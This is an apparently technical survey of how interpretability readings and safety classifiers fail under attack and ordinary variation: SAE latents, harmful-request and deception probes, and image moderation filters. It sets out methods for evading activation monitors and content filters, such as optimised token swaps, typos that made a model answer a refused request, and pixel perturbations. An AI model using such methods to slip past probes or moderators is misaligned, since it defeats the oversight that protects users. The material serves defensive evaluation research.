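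In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well the gradient ranks candidate swaps. They used GCG to activate SAE latents of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, and tested extra swaps during the runs. Among swaps from the gradient's shortlist, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly over the ranking, although the top ranks produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. When the candidates came from the language model's next-token predictions instead, the gradient ranked many of the helpful ones poorly.

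GCG's results also varied between runs. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated it from the same starting text, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to 20% of the latent's highest activation on ordinary text. Their own search, which starts without gradients and then mixes gradient-based and gradient-free candidates, beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 latents. A failed search is weak evidence that a concept reading is robust, because another run or a better method may succeed.

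Requiring natural text makes the search harder. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG reached lower activations when they penalized unnatural text more strongly. Ebrahimi and colleagues imposed stricter conditions when they attacked a word-level sentiment classifier. Each replacement had to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and function words such as "the" could not be replaced. With one or two swaps, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

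### One token against an SAE

Li and colleagues adapted GCG to attack SAE readings of three open models from 2024: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The SAEs had between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, the researchers chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts from opposite categories:

| Dataset | Text to alter | Unrelated text |
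|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful request | Harmless request |
| AG News | Business headline | Sports headline |
| SST2 | Positive film comment | Negative film comment |
| Art & Science | Sentence on art or the humanities | Sentence on science or technology |

They added a short phrase asking what the sentence was about and read the SAE at the final token. They measured the concept overlap between two texts as the share of the k strongest latents in one that were also among the k strongest in the other, where k was the number of latents active for the unrelated text. If k is 100 and the texts share 28 of these latents, the overlap is 28%. All pairs started with an overlap below 30%, or below 35% for the smaller Gemma model.

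Because overlap is a count, the search took its gradient from a smoother quantity, the cosine similarity of the SAE's scores before the SAE sets most of them to zero. It then measured the actual overlap for each candidate and kept the best one.

The attacker could replace or add only one token. For a text with n tokens, Li and colleagues ran n attacks that each replaced a different token, plus one that added a token at the end, and averaged the results. A real attacker would choose the most effective position, so these averages probably understate the threat.

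On AdvBench, with the larger Gemma model and its widest SAE, the attack nearly doubled the average overlap with the unrelated text. In one published example from the film comments, a single swap raised it from 29.2% to 67.3%. When the goal was only to move the reading away from the original, the overlap with the original text fell from 100% to between 20% and 30%. Results for the other models and datasets followed the same trends. (The altered texts also partly worked on other language models, which a later section covers.)

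Li and colleagues then attacked five individual latents per text. They could manipulate over 60% of these latents, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. Some had been among the strongest in the original text. In one headline, a swap moved a latent from 8th place to 3,006th.

They also switched off a few latents with clear labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents. One responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". The attack replaced a word earlier in the sentence than "hurled", and the latent no longer fired on "hurled". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works on labelled latents in general.

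### Latents that would not switch on

When Li and colleagues tried to switch on the latents with the lowest activation in a text, the attack consistently failed. They attribute this mainly to dead latents, which don't become active on any input.

An SAE latent is dead when its score stays below the activation threshold for every activation the language model produces. Because a dead latent contributes nothing to the SAE's reconstruction, the reconstruction error provides no gradient that could revive it during training. No text can activate it either, so no attack can change its output, but it also can't detect anything.

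Li and colleagues didn't check which of the failed latents were dead. Some may have been usable but started too far from the threshold for one token to activate them. When the researchers aimed the attack at a particular unrelated text, they chose latents that were active for that text, so these were not dead. The attack could switch on many of them.

### How much of the change comes from rewording?

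SAE readings also change when a replacement word isn't optimised to change them. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to replace one token in each text with a synonym, and averaged the results over 50 such versions. The overlap with the original reading fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. A synonym therefore reduced the overlap by about 30%, compared with 70–80% for an optimised token.

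The ordinary synonyms never changed whether a selected latent was active, whereas optimised tokens switched off many of the strongest latents. The synonym result is not very informative for latents with the lowest activation, because the optimised attack couldn't activate them either.

An SAE's cutoff may explain why so many concepts change when the text's meaning stays the same. A TopK SAE, the type Li and colleagues used for Llama 3, keeps only the k latents with the highest scores. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00. If rewording lowers the second score by 0.02, the SAE keeps the third latent instead of the second, although the evidence for both concepts has barely changed.

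Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how paraphrasing a text changes which latents are active in GPT-2, an older language model. They used a TopK SAE that keeps only the 128 highest-scoring latents active. The active latents closest to the cutoff were no longer active after paraphrasing 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. In 54% of the examples, the scores just above and below the cutoff differed by less than 0.01.

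They also trained SAEs with different values of k. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction of the activations, but lowered the chance that a rarely active latent stayed on under a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%. A developer who chooses k for reconstruction alone may make these latents less reliable. Training the SAE to rank the original latents above their closest competitors raised that chance by 8.83 percentage points, but this was tested on paraphrases, and optimised tokens may be harder to resist.

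The SAEs for Gemma 2 give each latent its own threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of latents. But Li and colleagues' overlap measure counts the k strongest latents for every SAE, so small changes near that cutoff can lower the measured overlap for these SAEs too. Such small changes can't explain why a latent falls from 8th place to 3,006th.

Rewording can go beyond swapping single synonyms. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write texts similar to those on which a latent had fired, then counted how often the latent fired again. It found latents that seemed easy to interpret but often stayed off on the new texts. The next section covers other everyday variation, such as typos and changes of style.

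Li and colleagues' attack didn't require the new token to preserve the meaning, which is a harder problem for their result. They assumed that a small edit distance implies a small change in meaning. But many replacements in the published examples were fragments of computer code or words from another language, and one turned a headline about falling sales into one about falling defences. When an edit changes the meaning of the text, some change in the concepts is correct.

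A stray fragment of code in a film comment doesn't explain why the comment's SAE reading comes to resemble that of an unrelated comment. Li and colleagues note that the best overlap they reached between an altered text and an unrelated one was only about 15 percentage points lower than the overlap between a text and a version of it reworded with synonyms.

### The probes that barely changed

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the language model's activations, one for each model and dataset, to test whether the model still represented the original topic. The probes detected harmful requests, business headlines, positive comments, or sentences about art and the humanities, and each was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 altered texts. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of cases each probe missed.

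| Model | AdvBench | AG News | SST2 | Art & Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The largest increase was 4.5 points, or 27 more misses among 600 texts. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed the SAE readings without substantially changing the language model's own representation. The models' summaries of the altered texts rarely mentioned the inserted tokens.

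The four broad topics were still readable after the attack, but this doesn't show that the rest of the activation was unchanged, because each probe measures only one direction. The SAE computes its reading from the activation alone, so some part of the activation must have changed enough to alter that reading.

The attack was designed to fool SAE latents, not linear probes, so its results don't show that probes are more robust than SAEs. Suppose a latent has the weights (0.1, 1) and a probe has the weights (1, 0.1). A search aimed at the latent finds a swap that moves the activation by (0, −3), which lowers the latent's score by 3 and the probe's by only 0.3. A swap that moved the activation by (−3, 0) would lower the probe's score by 3, but the search would discard it because it would lower the latent's score by only 0.3.

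A change optimised against something other than the probe may act like random noise on the probe. As in the zebra example, random noise moves a score far less than a targeted change of the same size.

The probes may really be harder to fool with one token. A topic such as "business" usually depends on several words, so most of the evidence remains after one swap, whereas a narrow latent may depend on a single phrase. A probe also produces only one score, so no other score can displace it. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the simpler one that no attack targeted the probes.

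A fair comparison would run the same search with the same one-token limit against each probe's own score, and check that the altered text still contained the concept. Li and colleagues didn't do this. Their experiment shows that these SAE readings are fragile, but not how many tokens an attacker would need to change to fool the probes. Probes can fail when the input is changed more. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, showed that optimised inputs can defeat monitors that check a language model's activations for harmful behaviour, including linear probes.

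## How often do text probes fail with no attacker at all?

Text probes fail so often under ordinary variation that an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. About three typing errors per message raised the share of malicious prompts that one probe missed from 2.6% to 14.6%. Another did no better than chance when the writing style changed, and probes for harmful requests flagged roughly a third of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Nobody had optimised these inputs to fool a probe. Researchers who fool a probe by editing a few tokens therefore need to show that arbitrary edits of the same size have less effect, as Li and colleagues did for SAE readings with their synonym test.

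### Typing errors

Over 40% of real prompts contain typing errors or faulty grammar, according to a survey cited in *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026). David and colleagues simulated typing errors by replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours in prompts to three small open models. At the altered token, the activation's direction changed by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length barely changed. About ten tokens later, the change in direction was less than 15% as large.

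Turning an activation of length R by an angle θ moves it a distance of

2R · sin(θ/2)

A linear probe's score can change by at most ‖w‖ times this distance. The distance is 0.85R for a turn of 50 degrees and 0.13R for a turn of 7.5 degrees (15% of 50), so the largest possible change in the score is about 6.5 times smaller ten tokens after the typo.

Many probes use only the activation at the end of the user's message. A typo in the last word changes this activation more than one early in a long message, whose effect has mostly faded by then. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end rotated the final activation by 4.7 degrees. Replacing the closing question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees, not far below the 34.6 degrees between the final activations of two different prompts.

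David and colleagues then trained a linear probe on this model to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. They changed an average of 3.3 characters in each test prompt, mostly near the end, with a mix of typos, wrong capitals and altered punctuation. The table gives the percentage of malicious prompts the probe caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of benign ones.

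| Linear probe | Clean prompts | Prompts with errors | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the end of the message | 97.4 | 85.4 | 12.0 |
| Same position, trained on text with errors | 97.5 | 93.8 | 3.7 |
| Reads the end of an added suffix | 99.3 | 98.7 | 0.6 |

The first probe's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer looking only at AUC would hardly have noticed the damage. A small neural network at the same position lost 12.5 points, which suggests that the position mattered more than the type of classifier.

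The suffix in the last row is a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens that the developer adds after the user's message. The developer retrains the probe to read the end of the suffix, where the effect of a typo has faded. The system then discards the suffix's computation and answers the original message. This method closed 95% of the gap. Training on text with errors closed less of it, perhaps because the developer has to guess which errors users will make.

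The suffix did not reduce the loss from typing errors on unfamiliar data. David and colleagues also trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. On the seven datasets with both kinds of prompt, the ordinary probe caught an average of 38.9% of clean malicious prompts and the suffix probe 47.2%. Typing errors lowered these rates by 3.5 and 4.5 points, respectively. These small losses don't show robustness, because both probes already missed most malicious prompts and had few detections to lose. Changing the dataset seems to lower detection far more than typing errors do, although results on the seven datasets are not directly comparable with those on the full mix.

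Errors spread through the whole message are also harder to handle. Designs that combine every token lost at most 0.5 points when the errors were near the end, but between 3.8 and 16.8 points when every second word had a typo. Another model, used as a judge, rated the language model's response as equivalent for only 50–76% of these prompts, depending on the language model and the kind of prompt. Some of the probe's errors may therefore come from a change in how the language model interpreted the text.

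### Changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to lie. Linear probes on the last token of the answer separated the two sets of answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998.

Kumar then added a style instruction, such as answering like a pirate, to both versions and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles. The table gives the AUC of the original probes, without retraining, for four of the styles and the average across all eight. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

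| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Pirate | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Formal academic | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Robotic | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Sarcastic | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Average of eight | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Robustness rose from the 1B model to the 4B model, then fell in larger models. Kumar attributes the fall to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues that the probe had learned. This doesn't explain why the 1B model did worse than the 4B model, because Kumar notes that the 1B model followed style instructions poorly, which should have protected its probe.

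Kumar next trained probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The probes' average AUC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse came entirely from narrow training data.

The comparison probes in the same experiment cast doubt on this. They were trained only on plain answers but scored 0.916 and 0.921 on those four styles, whereas the original probes had averaged 0.78 and 0.49. Training on varied styles therefore added only about 0.06. For the 27B model, Kumar had switched layers, which may account for much of the remaining improvement. The paper gives no corresponding reason for the 4B model.

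It is also unclear whether these probes detect lies. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie or had not tried. In the two models Kumar checked, the probes flagged these answers as reliably as the real lies. They may be detecting the instruction to deceive, which is present in both cases. When Kumar applied the original probes to a dataset in which a model's answer contradicts its own estimated belief, the AUC ranged from 0.75 for the 12B model to 0.15 for the 27B model. At 0.15, the probe usually ranks an honest answer as more deceptive than a deceptive one.

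### Is the probe or the model at fault?

A probe trained on clean text may fail on altered text because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model no longer represents the concept clearly. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by both training and testing probes on altered text. Their probes classified statements as true or false in ten open models. The alterations included typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish.

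The probes' AUC fell as the text became less like the model's training data. Haller and colleagues estimated this similarity from the probability the model assigned to each statement. The probes had been trained on the altered text, so a mismatch between their training and test text can't explain the drop. The AUC also fell on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's own representation of truth is fragile.

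The share of the loss that retraining can fix probably differs between concepts. For malicious prompts, training the probe on text that contained errors recovered 8.3 of the 12 points lost, so most of that loss came from how David and colleagues had first trained it. A developer can fix such a loss with better training examples, but retraining the probe can't recover information that the activations no longer carry.

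### Harmless requests with alarming words

A probe for harmful requests might respond to dangerous-sounding words instead of what the user wants. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, as part of a study of whether developers can reuse a probe after replacing a model. He trained probes on four base models using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. One safe prompt is about how to kill a computer process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person.

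Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs, and the probes mostly still worked. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along w, so a large angle doesn't have to damage the probe. For the same reason, the angles that David and colleagues measured after a typo don't necessarily mean that a probe would fail.

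The probes did worse on prompts from other sources. At their default threshold, they flagged 59–81% of toxic prompts and 0–3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29–42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign, rising to 38–68% on the reasoning models. The labels came from the benchmark's moderation process, so some of the "benign" labels may be debatable.

When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the other set. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would make the probes miss even more, so a different threshold wouldn't solve the problem.

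Tsatsos also trained a text-only classifier on counts of short character sequences. On XSTest, the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, which suggests that they detect more than words. On the new prompts, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. But he cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts matched probes at detecting malicious inputs.

How a probe combines its token scores can make this problem worse. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that monitor conversations about chemical and biological weapons as the model writes. Many of these probes give most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a few technical terms can trigger an alarm in a legitimate expert discussion. False alarms persisted even when the training data included many harmless expert conversations.

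He and colleagues instead averaged the scores within windows of 16 tokens and based the decision on the average of the eight highest windows. During training, they also penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. On biological topics, the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.982, compared with 0.974 for an earlier windowed probe. But the windows overlap, so a single extreme token can raise 16 of them, more than the eight that count. The new rule alone therefore doesn't guarantee that evidence comes from several parts of a conversation.

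They also wrote 448 harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms, in settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the regular test data. A language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse, so the weakness isn't specific to probes.

### From everyday errors to attacks

The same reliance on wording that causes false alarms also gives an attacker an easy way to hide a harmful request. Take an invented probe with

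score = 2c + m − 1.5

where c is 1 if the text contains an alarming word, m is 1 if the request is harmful, and each is otherwise 0. A harmless request with an alarming word scores 0.5, so the probe flags it. A harmful request with the word scores 1.5, but rephrasing it without the word lowers the score to −0.5. The probe then misses it, although the request is just as harmful.

Some of these changes need no optimisation. David and colleagues point out that an attacker could add typos without access to the model. In one of their examples, a typo in every second word also led Llama-3.1-8B to answer a malicious request it had refused when spelled correctly.

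Tests on ordinary variation are much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks than about accidental failures. Suppose that 1% of the possible sets of three typos would make a probe miss a given prompt. In a test with one random set per prompt, the probe would appear 99% robust. But an attacker who can see whether the probe flags each attempt would have a 95% chance of finding a set that works in 300 random tries. An attacker with access to the gradient may need far fewer.

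Neither Kumar nor David and colleagues report testing their remedies against such a search, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their probe against an attacker who optimises against it. The suffix works because the effect of an ordinary typo fades within a few tokens, but an attacker can look for a token whose effect lasts. Li and colleagues' search found such tokens for SAEs. The tokens changed the readings at the end of a phrase added after the text, a setup much like the suffix.

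## How easily are image and multimodal moderation classifiers fooled?

An attacker who has the image encoder behind a moderation classifier can usually fool the classifier with an invisible change to the image. LAION's detector caught 99.6% of unsafe images without an attack, 28.2% when the attacker knew only the encoder, and 0% when the attacker knew the whole detector. Moderation models that write their verdict as text failed less often in published tests, but probably partly because the attacks on them were weaker.

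### Two kinds of moderator

An embedding-based moderator makes decisions from the output of an encoder such as CLIP, using either a trained head or a list of concept vectors with a similarity threshold for each. This design needs little additional training because the encoder has already learned most of what moderation requires. LAION, for example, trained its head on only 240,000 samples.

Four of the five conventional classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested in 2024 follow this design. Stable Diffusion's filter uses concept vectors, while MultiHeaded and LAION's detector use trained heads. Q16 compares the image with two learned text vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative. The fifth, NudeNet, has no such encoder, because its developers trained the whole network on 160,000 labelled images.

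A generative moderator is a language model that takes an image, often with a written policy and a conversation, and writes a verdict such as "unsafe". It too has an image encoder, sometimes CLIP, but many more layers lie between the embedding and the verdict, and the verdict also depends on the text.

### What an audit found in Stable Diffusion's filter

Stable Diffusion's developers released the image generator to the public in August 2022 with a safety filter. They published the filter's code but didn't document its design. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code of version 1.4 what happens to each image:

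1. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding of the finished image.
2. The filter compares the embedding with three "special care" vectors. If the image is close enough to any of them, the filter lowers the thresholds used in the next step.
3. The filter computes the cosine similarity between the embedding and 17 other concept vectors, and blacks out the image if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold.

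For example, suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.25 and an image has a similarity of 0.24. The image passes. If it is also close to a special care vector and the threshold drops to 0.23, the filter blocks it. (These numbers are invented.)

Rando and colleagues recovered the hidden names of the concepts by computing the embeddings of many candidate words and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sexual content. The three special care concepts represented children, so the filter was stricter about sexual images that might show them.

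The filter can only detect the concepts on its list, and none of them covered violence or gore, so it let such images through without any attack. A more robust encoder wouldn't have helped.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the names to spare users from explicit words, whereas natolambert explained the secrecy as a barrier to reverse-engineering. Rando and colleagues considered the developers' concern valid but thought secrecy did more harm. If the list had been public, a company building an app on Stable Diffusion would have known to add its own filter for violence. The researchers recommended that developers document their safety measures, publish known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones.

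The audit also found that the filter often missed explicit content when it was only one part of a detailed scene. One such scene evaded the filter about half the time. A simplified model shows why. Suppose an image's embedding is the sum of one vector for each thing in the picture, and that these vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other. If one of n things matches a forbidden concept, the cosine similarity with that concept is

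1 / √n

With a threshold of 0.45, the filter would block the image if it contained three other things (a similarity of 0.50) but not if it contained four (0.447), even though the explicit part is the same. Unlike the small pixel changes in earlier sections, this attack visibly changes the rest of the picture and needs no gradient. Rando and colleagues suggested checking separate parts of each image, which would stop the other parts from diluting the score.

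The filter also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 generated images of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, none of them sexually explicit. It rejected no images when the researchers replaced his name with that of Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz, or with "a man" or "a woman". Rando and colleagues found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the "NSFW" concept. A concept vector carries over the associations the encoder learned from the web, and a developer can't find them by reading the list of concepts.

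### The attack on LAION's detector

Croce and colleagues tested attacks on LAION's detector that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, under two assumptions about how much the attacker knew.

In the grey-box attack, the attacker had the CLIP encoder but not the head. To make an unsafe image look safe, the attacker collected 16 safe images and solved

minimise the sum of ‖e(x + δ) − e(y)‖² over the 16 safe images y

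where e is the embedding scaled to length one. They used 200 steps of a PGD variant. Minimising this sum is equivalent to moving the embedding towards the average of the 16 safe embeddings, much as Brown and Kvinge moved concept images towards an average activation.

In the white-box attack, the attacker also had access to the detector's head and could follow the gradient of the detector's own score. This attack used the same budget and number of steps. The table shows the percentage of images that the detector classified correctly.

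| What the attacker knew | Unsafe images | Safe images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| The encoder | 28.2 | 13.1 |
| The encoder and the head | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows the reverse attack, which makes safe images look unsafe. The attacker only needs to replace the 16 safe images with unsafe ones.

Attacks in both directions could affect datasets collected from the web. LAION made a safer edition of LAION-5B by using the detector to remove 176 million images, about 3% of the dataset. Croce and colleagues warn that someone could alter unsafe images before putting them online, so that a future edition would include them. The reverse attack could get harmless images removed. LAION also removed links to known child abuse material by matching hashes, a method that doesn't use the detector's score.

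### Why the encoder is enough

The head receives nothing but the embedding. If an altered unsafe image had exactly the same embedding as a safe one, every possible head would give both the same score. The attacker doesn't need to match the embedding exactly either. A linear head's score, like any linear probe's, changes by at most ‖w‖ times the distance the embedding moves, so an embedding close enough to those of clearly safe images will get a similar score. The attacker doesn't know the weights w, but does know that LAION trained the head to give safe images low scores. Any other head trained for the same purpose would have the same weakness. This argument doesn't require the head to be linear, as long as its score changes gradually. (Qu and colleagues list LAION's head as a linear probe, while Croce and colleagues describe a small network with four layers.)

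The attack without the head still failed on 28.2% of unsafe images. To see how that can happen, suppose unsafe images lie around 1 on a single axis, safe ones lie around 0, and the attack moves an unsafe image from 1 to 0.3. A head with its boundary at 0.5 now classifies the image as safe, but one with its boundary at 0.2 still classifies it as unsafe. An attacker who has the head knows where the boundary is and can move the image past it.

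A boundary nearer the safe images would also explain why the reverse attack worked better, since safe images would have a shorter distance to cross it. Croce and colleagues didn't test this, and there could be other explanations, for example that the 16 unsafe images made a better target.

The same attack was even more effective against a detector with no trained head, which Croce and colleagues built to find the most similar image in a small labelled collection and copy its label. With a different CLIP encoder, this detector caught 99.4% of unsafe images before the attack and 4.2% afterwards, even though the attacker didn't know which images were in the collection. It may be easier to fool because it uses the same similarity measure that the attack optimises, but the change of encoder makes the comparison uncertain.

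DINO, an encoder trained on images without text, has the same problem as CLIP. A similar detector built on DINO fell from 86.8% to 12.7% in a version of the test that added a middle category for borderline images. Encoders trained on attacked images, discussed in the section on defences, did much better.

### What UnsafeBench measured

The 2024 study by Qu and colleagues covers more classifiers. Besides the five conventional ones, it includes three vision-language models, which are language models that accept images. Two of these, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, are open models, and the third is OpenAI's GPT-4V. The study's benchmark, UnsafeBench, has about 10,000 images in 11 categories, including sexual, violent and hateful content. About half come from LAION-5B and the rest from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures.

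The robustness test used random samples of 500 images that a classifier had labelled correctly, and the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The sampling was repeated three times. One of the attacks, DeepFool, repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps towards it. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on the LAION-5B images.

| Classifier | Random noise | Single gradient step | DeepFool | PGD | Average |
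|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 41.7 |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0 | 70.7 | 32.1 | 0.1 | 50.7 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 100.0 | 60.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| LAION detector | 99.9 | 60.3 | 42.3 | 0.1 | 50.7 |
| NudeNet | 100.0 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 29.9 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 78.4 | 45.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 62.1 | 16.3 | 47.2 | 56.3 |

Qu and colleagues summarise robustness as an average across attack methods, which runs from about 30% to 51% for the conventional classifiers. This average makes the classifiers look much safer than they are, because random noise, which had almost no effect, counts for a quarter of it. A real attacker would choose the most effective method, and PGD fooled each of the five classifiers on at least 99.8% of the images. The results were similar on AI-generated images, where PGD succeeded at least 99.7% of the time.

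NudeNet has the lowest average, and from this Qu and colleagues conclude that building on a large pretrained model such as CLIP gives more robustness than training a small classifier from scratch. The CLIP-based classifiers withstood the single-step attack better, but they had no meaningful advantage against PGD.

AI-generated images were generally easier to attack. For instance, the Stable Diffusion filter's robust accuracy under the single-step attack was 60.3% on real-world images and 35.3% on AI-generated ones. The classifiers were less confident about AI-generated images even before the attack, which suggests that these images were closer to the decision boundary. The difference isn't visible under PGD, because robust accuracy fell to almost zero on both kinds of image.

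The conventional classifiers also made errors without an attack. When Qu and colleagues turned correctly classified photographs into oil paintings or split them into grids, accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer. They used only 17 original photographs for this test, after removing variations whose content had changed.

### Were the vision-language models attacked as hard?

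LLaVA and InstructBLIP kept 71.2% and 47.2% of their correct answers under PGD, while the conventional classifiers kept almost none. But the attacks on the two kinds of model differed. PGD can push a conventional classifier's score directly across the threshold. A vision-language model replies in text, so Qu and colleagues changed the image to make a chosen answer, such as "unsafe", more probable, then used a separate text classifier to decide whether the reply meant safe or unsafe.

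The results suggest that PGD didn't search thoroughly on the two vision-language models. It succeeded more often than DeepFool on every conventional classifier, but less often on both of these models. All of DeepFool's successes were within the same perturbation budget, so PGD could in principle have found them too. On InstructBLIP, PGD failed on 47.2% of images and DeepFool on 16.3%. If both attacks used the same images, PGD missed a successful perturbation on at least 30.9% of them.

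The lowest figure for each model is therefore a better estimate of its robustness, which is at most 45.8% for LLaVA and 16.3% for InstructBLIP. Combining the attacks, or running them for more than 100 steps, could lower both figures. The two models may still be harder to fool with the same effort than the conventional classifiers, but the gap is smaller than the PGD results suggest.

Random noise changed 5.5% of LLaVA's answers but almost none of the conventional classifiers' decisions. Some of the successful attacks on LLaVA may therefore not have needed any optimisation.

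GPT-4V was the most accurate classifier on unaltered images, with an overall F1 score of 0.71, but Qu and colleagues couldn't test its robustness to attacks because they had no access to its gradients.

Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled images to produce a moderator called PerspectiveVision. On images from UnsafeBench, it kept 92.6% of its correct answers under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool. This improvement is surprisingly large, given that the training included no attacked images. Fine-tuning may have made the model more robust, or it may have made the model so confident that the gradient became less useful to the attacker. They don't describe an attack designed to distinguish between these explanations.

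### Moving an image towards an unrelated text

In a shared image–text space like CLIP's, an attacker can also use a sentence as the target instead of a set of images. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, tested this on ImageBind, an encoder that also handles sound and thermal images. They paired 100 photographs with randomly chosen class names, each written as a short caption. For each pair, they used PGD to minimise

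1 − cos(e(x + δ), t)

where t is the embedding of the unrelated caption. They then had ImageBind classify each altered photograph by finding the closest caption. The table shows how often it chose the attacker's caption and the average cosine similarity between the two.

| Budget per pixel value | Attacker's caption chosen | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0.09 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 |
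| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 |

The altered photographs were much closer to the false captions than ordinary photographs were to their correct ones. Ordinary photographs and their correct captions had an average similarity of only 0.29, and ImageBind matched them correctly 67% of the time.

This matters for any filter that compares images with text vectors. Matching images and texts are not very close in such a space, so the filter's threshold must be low to catch anything. An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm can exceed that threshold by a wide margin, and only needs to exceed it for one concept. To hide an unsafe image from a filter like Stable Diffusion's, the attacker has to keep the similarity to all 17 concepts low. However, the concepts are closely related, so a change that lowers one similarity will probably lower many of the others. Qu and colleagues' PGD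 result for that filter is consistent with this.

In the experiment closest to moderation, Zhang and colleagues altered harmless thermal images of street scenes to match a text about an armed criminal. PandaGPT, a language model that receives ImageBind embeddings, then described the original and altered images. Another model classified none of the descriptions of the original images as unsafe, but about two-thirds of the descriptions of the altered ones (the paper gives both 64% and 68%). The attack optimised only the embedding and didn't use PandaGPT's weights. An attack on the encoder can therefore affect a generative moderator that uses it, although PandaGPT was describing the images here, not applying a safety policy.

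Attackers can sometimes fool a classifier without access to its encoder's weights. Zhang and colleagues also attacked Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon that returned only its outputs. They optimised images on public encoders, then refined them through repeated queries to Titan. This fooled a Titan-based classifier on 42% of 50 images, compared with 3% without the queries. At the prices they report, the attack cost about $1.08 per image, or roughly 18,000 near-identical queries, which a provider might notice.

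Later work suggests that filtering the input can help. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Illusion* that attack success on ImageBind fell to near zero after a generative model cleaned the images. Zhang and colleagues had already defeated a simpler cleaning step, JPEG compression, by including it when optimising their attack, so such a result depends on whether the attacker knows about the defence.

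### Guard models that read images and text together

Some content is harmful only in combination. A photograph of a household chemical and the question "how much of this is dangerous?" may each be harmless, but together they could be a request for help with poisoning someone. A moderator that checks each part separately can miss this, while one that combines them gives the attacker a new option. Take an invented moderator with

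score = image score + text score − 0.8

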